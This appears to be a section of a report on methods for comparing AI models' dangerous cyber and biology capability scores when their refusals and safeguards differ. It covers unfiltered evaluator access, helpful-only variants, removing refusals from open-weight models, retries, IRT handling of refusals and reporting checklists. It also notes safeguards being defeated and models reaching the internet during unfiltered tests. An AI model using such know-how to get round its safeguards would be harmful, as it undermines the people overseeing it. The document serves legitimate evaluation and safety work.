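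Even the gpt-oss study offers little evidence on chemistry. OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risk as one category, but all eight tests in the study concern biology. *BioTIER* doesn't cover chemical weapons either, and SecureBio lists chemistry among its planned extensions. Marshall and colleagues cite work by the research organisation RAND that found substantial biological and chemical knowledge in leading models, but that finding doesn't show how far open models trail. Any lag quoted for hazardous chemistry on this evidence is therefore taken from general estimates, which range from four months to nearly a year.

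## Ways to make comparisons like for like

Evaluators can deal with unequal refusals in several ways. Each makes only part of a comparison equal, and the most effective ones are available to the fewest people.

### Turning off the provider's filters

A developer can give an evaluator access to a closed model without the public version's filters, as CAISI and AISI have had for their cyber estimates. The closed model is then roughly comparable to an open-weight model on the evaluator's own servers, since both keep their trained refusals and neither has an outer filter. Trained refusals can still differ a lot between developers. Even with its biology filters off, the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the DNA-screening task that the "railfree" variant completed.

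Only developers can grant access to models without their safeguards, and they have mostly given it to government institutes and to contractors such as Irregular and SecureBio. Anthropic describes running cyber evaluations without these safeguards as standard practice. That is true for the company and its partners, but most academic groups have to test the public version. A developer could also, in principle, refuse access to an evaluator whose results it expects to dislike.

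Unfiltered tests can also be dangerous. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in cyber evaluations built by one partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet while its public cyber safeguards were off. OpenAI reports incidents in outside tests of its models. In one, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so agents could find their own tools, and the cyber classifiers were off. In another, a configuration error gave models internet access during Irregular's tests, which were supposed to be isolated. Anyone who runs unfiltered tests therefore needs strong containment, which a small research group may not be able to afford.

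### Testing a version trained not to refuse

Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to follow requests without safety refusals. Testing this version removes the effect of both layers of safeguards. OpenAI came close to this when it compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a non-refusing o3.

Laboratories use helpful-only versions of their models internally but seldom release them. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares what developers disclose about their safety tests. It lists two developers that tested a helpful-only model and two that mention no such version. A later comparison by the institute records helpful-only variants in the biology tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found no mention of biology or cyber evaluations for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

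Outsiders can remove the refusals from an open-weight model but not from a closed one. If they altered only the open-weight model, the two would still be mismatched, because the closed model would keep its refusals. Removing refusals also takes expertise and computing power, and it may change the model's skills, so an evaluator would have to check the altered version on harmless tasks. Even when neither model refuses, the two can differ in agent software, token budgets and extra training.

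### When a laboratory and an outsider test different versions

A laboratory that wants to know how dangerous its model could become will test it without safeguards. An outsider who tests the public version, which has safeguards but the same name, may get a much lower score. Both tests are valid, but their scores don't belong in the same column of a table because only one was run with safeguards.

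Claude Opus 5 shows how safety checks can change a comparison. *It was in the system card*, an onyxdigital blog post about Anthropic's published test results, reports that Anthropic gave its models 250 trials each at turning Firefox crashes into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 trials, Opus 5 in 131 and Mythos 5 in 221. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks* reports that safety checks blocked CyberGym tasks on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but that the older Opus 4.8 did run. Opus 5 therefore succeeded about six times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's test but was the less useful of the two in the outside test. This contrast is only suggestive, because the tests differ and Fireworks AI sells access to the DeepSeek model it was praising.

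LLM Stats lists a CyberGym score of 78.8% for Opus 4.8, but in Fireworks AI's test on the same benchmark, the model reached the first stage of validation on only 70 of 697 tasks. If a run has to reach that stage to count as a success, Opus 4.8 solved at most about 10% of the tasks. Differences in agent software and task selection may account for some of this gap, so it should not be attributed entirely to refusals.

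The most controlled comparison is OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-120b on Gryphon Free Response. The model scored about 0% as released and above 20% after fine-tuning, although extra training accounts for part of the gap.

Separate names for versions of a model with different safeguards help a little. Anthropic included CyberGym and ExploitBench in its system card for Mythos 5, and the public version, Fable 5, has extra safeguards. Outsiders who test Fable 5 can't check the Mythos 5 scores, but the different names at least give readers a reason not to expect the same results. A laboratory could solve most of the problem by publishing both versions' scores on each test.

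### Repeating attempts

Anyone who can pay for more runs can repeat a test, but this helps only with refusals that vary from run to run.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort a comparison. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, one developer reported cyber puzzles at pass@12 but often reported self-improvement tests at pass@1. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task, independently on each try, it scores 20% at pass@1 and 93% at pass@12.

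Giving every model the same number of tries isn't enough either. Suppose a second model is equally skilled but refuses half of its runs at random. Its chance of success per run is 10%, so it scores only 72% at pass@12. The evaluator can remove this difference by replacing refused runs until both models have made 12 real attempts at each task, which would take the second model about 24 runs per task. This can waste many tokens when refusals come late. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing in *CyberDualEval*, so 12 refused runs would use about 3 million tokens on one task.

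Evaluators can also reword prompts between runs to reduce refusals. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a ten-member network that includes the British and American institutes, allows this if evaluators document each change. They should also tune the prompts on different tasks from those used for the final score. The guide suggests keeping 20% to 30% of tasks for the final score as a starting point, which would leave only 20 to 30 tasks from a 100-task benchmark. Rewording may also affect models differently. When Saebo and colleagues added a stated purpose to their prompts, GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive and Opus 5.5 became stricter.

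### Comparing only tasks that every model attempted

An evaluator with task-by-task results can drop every task that any model refused and compare the models on the rest. This scores all the models on the same tasks, unlike a comparison of conditional scores, and requires no new runs.

Limiting a comparison to tasks that no provider objected to leaves mostly mild ones. In *CyberDualEval*, five services refused every demonstration and attack request, and Opus 5.5 accepted only about 221 of the explanation requests. A comparison of all ten models could therefore use at most about 221 of the 1,290 requests, none of which would test whether a model can build an attack.

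The set of tasks that every model answered also shrinks as more models are compared. If ten models each refuse a random 20% of the tasks, only about 11% remain. Real refusals overlap, so the loss would usually be smaller, but a single very strict model can still remove most of a benchmark.

Results on the remaining tasks may not generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A score on these tasks measures only accuracy on a smaller benchmark, which the strictest providers have in effect selected, so it is weak evidence about cyber or biology skill in general.

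### Reporting the refusals beside the score

The easiest remedy is to report a model's score as deployed, the share of test items it refused, and the bounds on its latent capability. This lets readers see how much the refusals could matter, although it doesn't make the scores like for like. Any evaluator who records refusals can report all three.

The table below uses invented numbers to show this remedy and the shared-task comparison for three models on a 100-task test. Between them, B and C refused 40 different tasks, leaving 60 that all three models attempted.

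| Model | Refused | Score as deployed | Possible score without refusals | Solved, of the 60 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 52% | 52% | 37 |
| B | 30% | 45% | 45% to 75% | 39 |
| C | 20% | 48% | 48% to 68% | 38 |

A leads by four points on the score as deployed, but the bounds show that B and C could each have scored above or below A. B would overtake A by solving 8 of the 30 tasks it refused, and C by solving 5 of the 20 it refused.

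B overtakes A on the shared tasks, but by only two tasks out of 60, which is well within the noise of a single run. Dropping C from the comparison could also reverse the order of A and B. B attempted 70 tasks and solved 45, so A would lead again if it solved 46 of the same 70. A would then have solved only 6 of the 30 tasks that B refused. If B did equally well on those, it would finish with 51%, one point behind A. The three models therefore can't be ranked on latent capability, although A is the best choice for a user who needs these tasks done today.

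Comparisons should report the share of refused prompts next to the score, because refusals can affect the score. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examined harm ratings of models' answers on a scale that put refusals in the lowest category. Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harm scores. The paper concludes that readers have to interpret such comparisons alongside each model's tendency to refuse.

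The refusal count should also separate policy refusals from cases where the model declines because it is unsure. When OpenAI ran its own test for false statements on Anthropic's models, the models refused up to 70% of the questions, which OpenAI took as a sign that they recognised their own uncertainty. A model that declines because it is unsure may well not know the answer, so counting that refusal as a failure is more defensible than counting a policy refusal as one.

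### Treating refusals as missing data

In an item response theory analysis, the evaluator can leave refused tasks out of the fit instead of scoring them as zeros. A model's estimated ability then depends only on the tasks it attempted, and a task's estimated difficulty only on the models that attempted it. Anyone with task-by-task results that mark refusals can do this.

Unlike a conditional score, this method accounts for how hard the attempted tasks were. In the earlier invented example, model Y had a higher conditional score than the better model X because Y refused all the hard tasks. An IRT fit that omits the refusals would rank X higher because X did better on the easy tasks, which both models attempted.

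The fit would also predict how Y would have done on the hard tasks. X solved 80% of the easy tasks and Y solved 70%, so X's odds of success were about 1.7 times Y's. The one-parameter model assumes that this ratio is the same for every task. Since X solved 40% of the hard tasks, it predicts that Y would solve 28%, but in the example Y would have solved only 20%. The fit ranks X and Y correctly but overestimates Y, because it doesn't account for Y being especially weak at the hard tasks. It would underestimate a closed model that was especially strong at the tasks it refused. For the five services that refused every attack in *CyberDualEval*, any estimate of their attack skill would be based on how well they explain flaws.

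More elaborate models also try to estimate the pattern of missing answers. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) describes methods that jointly estimate the properties of the questions and the tendency to leave answers out. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) applied a similar idea to an exam. On one group of questions, mostly in mathematics, people with more ability were more likely to answer, so penalising blanks was reasonable. That link was weak in logic and verbal comprehension. Ignoring all the blanks changed how the model grouped people and how accurate its difficulty estimates were. The right way to treat refusals in an AI benchmark may likewise vary by subject.

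AI results are less suited to these methods than school tests are. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that standard IRT assumes. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models, while Robitzsch's simulation of school tests used 1,500 students. Refusals in those 35 models largely reflect the policies of a few companies, so there are few independent cases from which to estimate how willingness relates to skill. A statistical model can still produce a precise-looking estimate from such data, but the estimate will depend heavily on its assumptions about the refused tasks.

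Evaluators can also estimate more than one ability. BenchMIRT, a tool from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, estimates which underlying abilities each question measures. In WildJailbreak, a benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless prompts, the harmful prompts mostly track safety and the harmless ones track general reasoning. The tool could help evaluators find benchmarks whose averages mix skill with willingness to answer, although it can't recover answers that a model never gave.

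### Whether a score with safeguards off is worth having

A score measured with safeguards off describes a system that almost no user has. A hospital choosing a model to defend its network gains nothing from a skill that the provider will block. Ranking models by such scores can also make a well-protected closed model look more dangerous than a less skilled open-weight model that the public can already use for attacks. Such a ranking would give developers no credit for their safeguards.

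This objection is right that the score as deployed is the better measure for choosing a product or judging what ordinary users can do now. But safeguards may not hold. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets none of the filters and can probably train away the refusals. AISI's experts have also defeated the biology safeguards of two leading systems. And even if a closed model's safeguards hold, open-weight models have matched earlier closed models on cyber tasks within about four to seven months. A government that looked only at deployed scores would get little warning of what people will soon be able to download.

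The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are another reason, because the models that reached the internet during those tests were running without their public safeguards. Unfiltered versions can therefore cause harm even if no customer uses them.

These reasons call for different tests. A test with only the outer filters off is a reasonable guide to what happens if a filter fails. A helpful-only version is a better guide to what happens if the weights are stolen, because a thief isn't limited by trained refusals.

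### What to look for in a methods section

NAAIMES asks evaluators to document most of the details that readers need, but its guide excludes tests of safeguards and doesn't fully cover tests of AI agents. It also concedes that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals, and recommends reading the logs to find them. Readers of a comparison should look for six things:

- The safeguards setting for every model, including the older ones that a lag estimate depends on. Evaluators should also explain why they chose the setting and report any jailbreaks they used.
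- The number of refusals per model, how the evaluator detected them, and whether they count as failures. If the evaluator detected refusals with a keyword search or another language model, people should have checked a sample of the results.
- The serving route, meaning the company or server that ran the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that refused on one interface to rate a pseudo-scientific claim, while the same version gave it a score of 25 in every run through the API. Agarwal (2026) found that Kimi K3's results shifted materially between a filtered service from its developer and unfiltered hosting elsewhere. The reasoning setting differed as well, so the filter may not explain the whole shift.
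- Whether fallback was on, which model answered the flagged tasks, and how many there were. Without this, a reader can't tell how much of a score such as Fable 5's belongs to an older model.
- The number of attempts per task, and whether the score uses the average or the best of them. Readers should also check whether the evaluator replaced refused runs.
- The date of the test and the exact model version. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, both models that had refused to rate the claim became more willing in their next release. Refusal rates can also change while a model keeps its name, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did.
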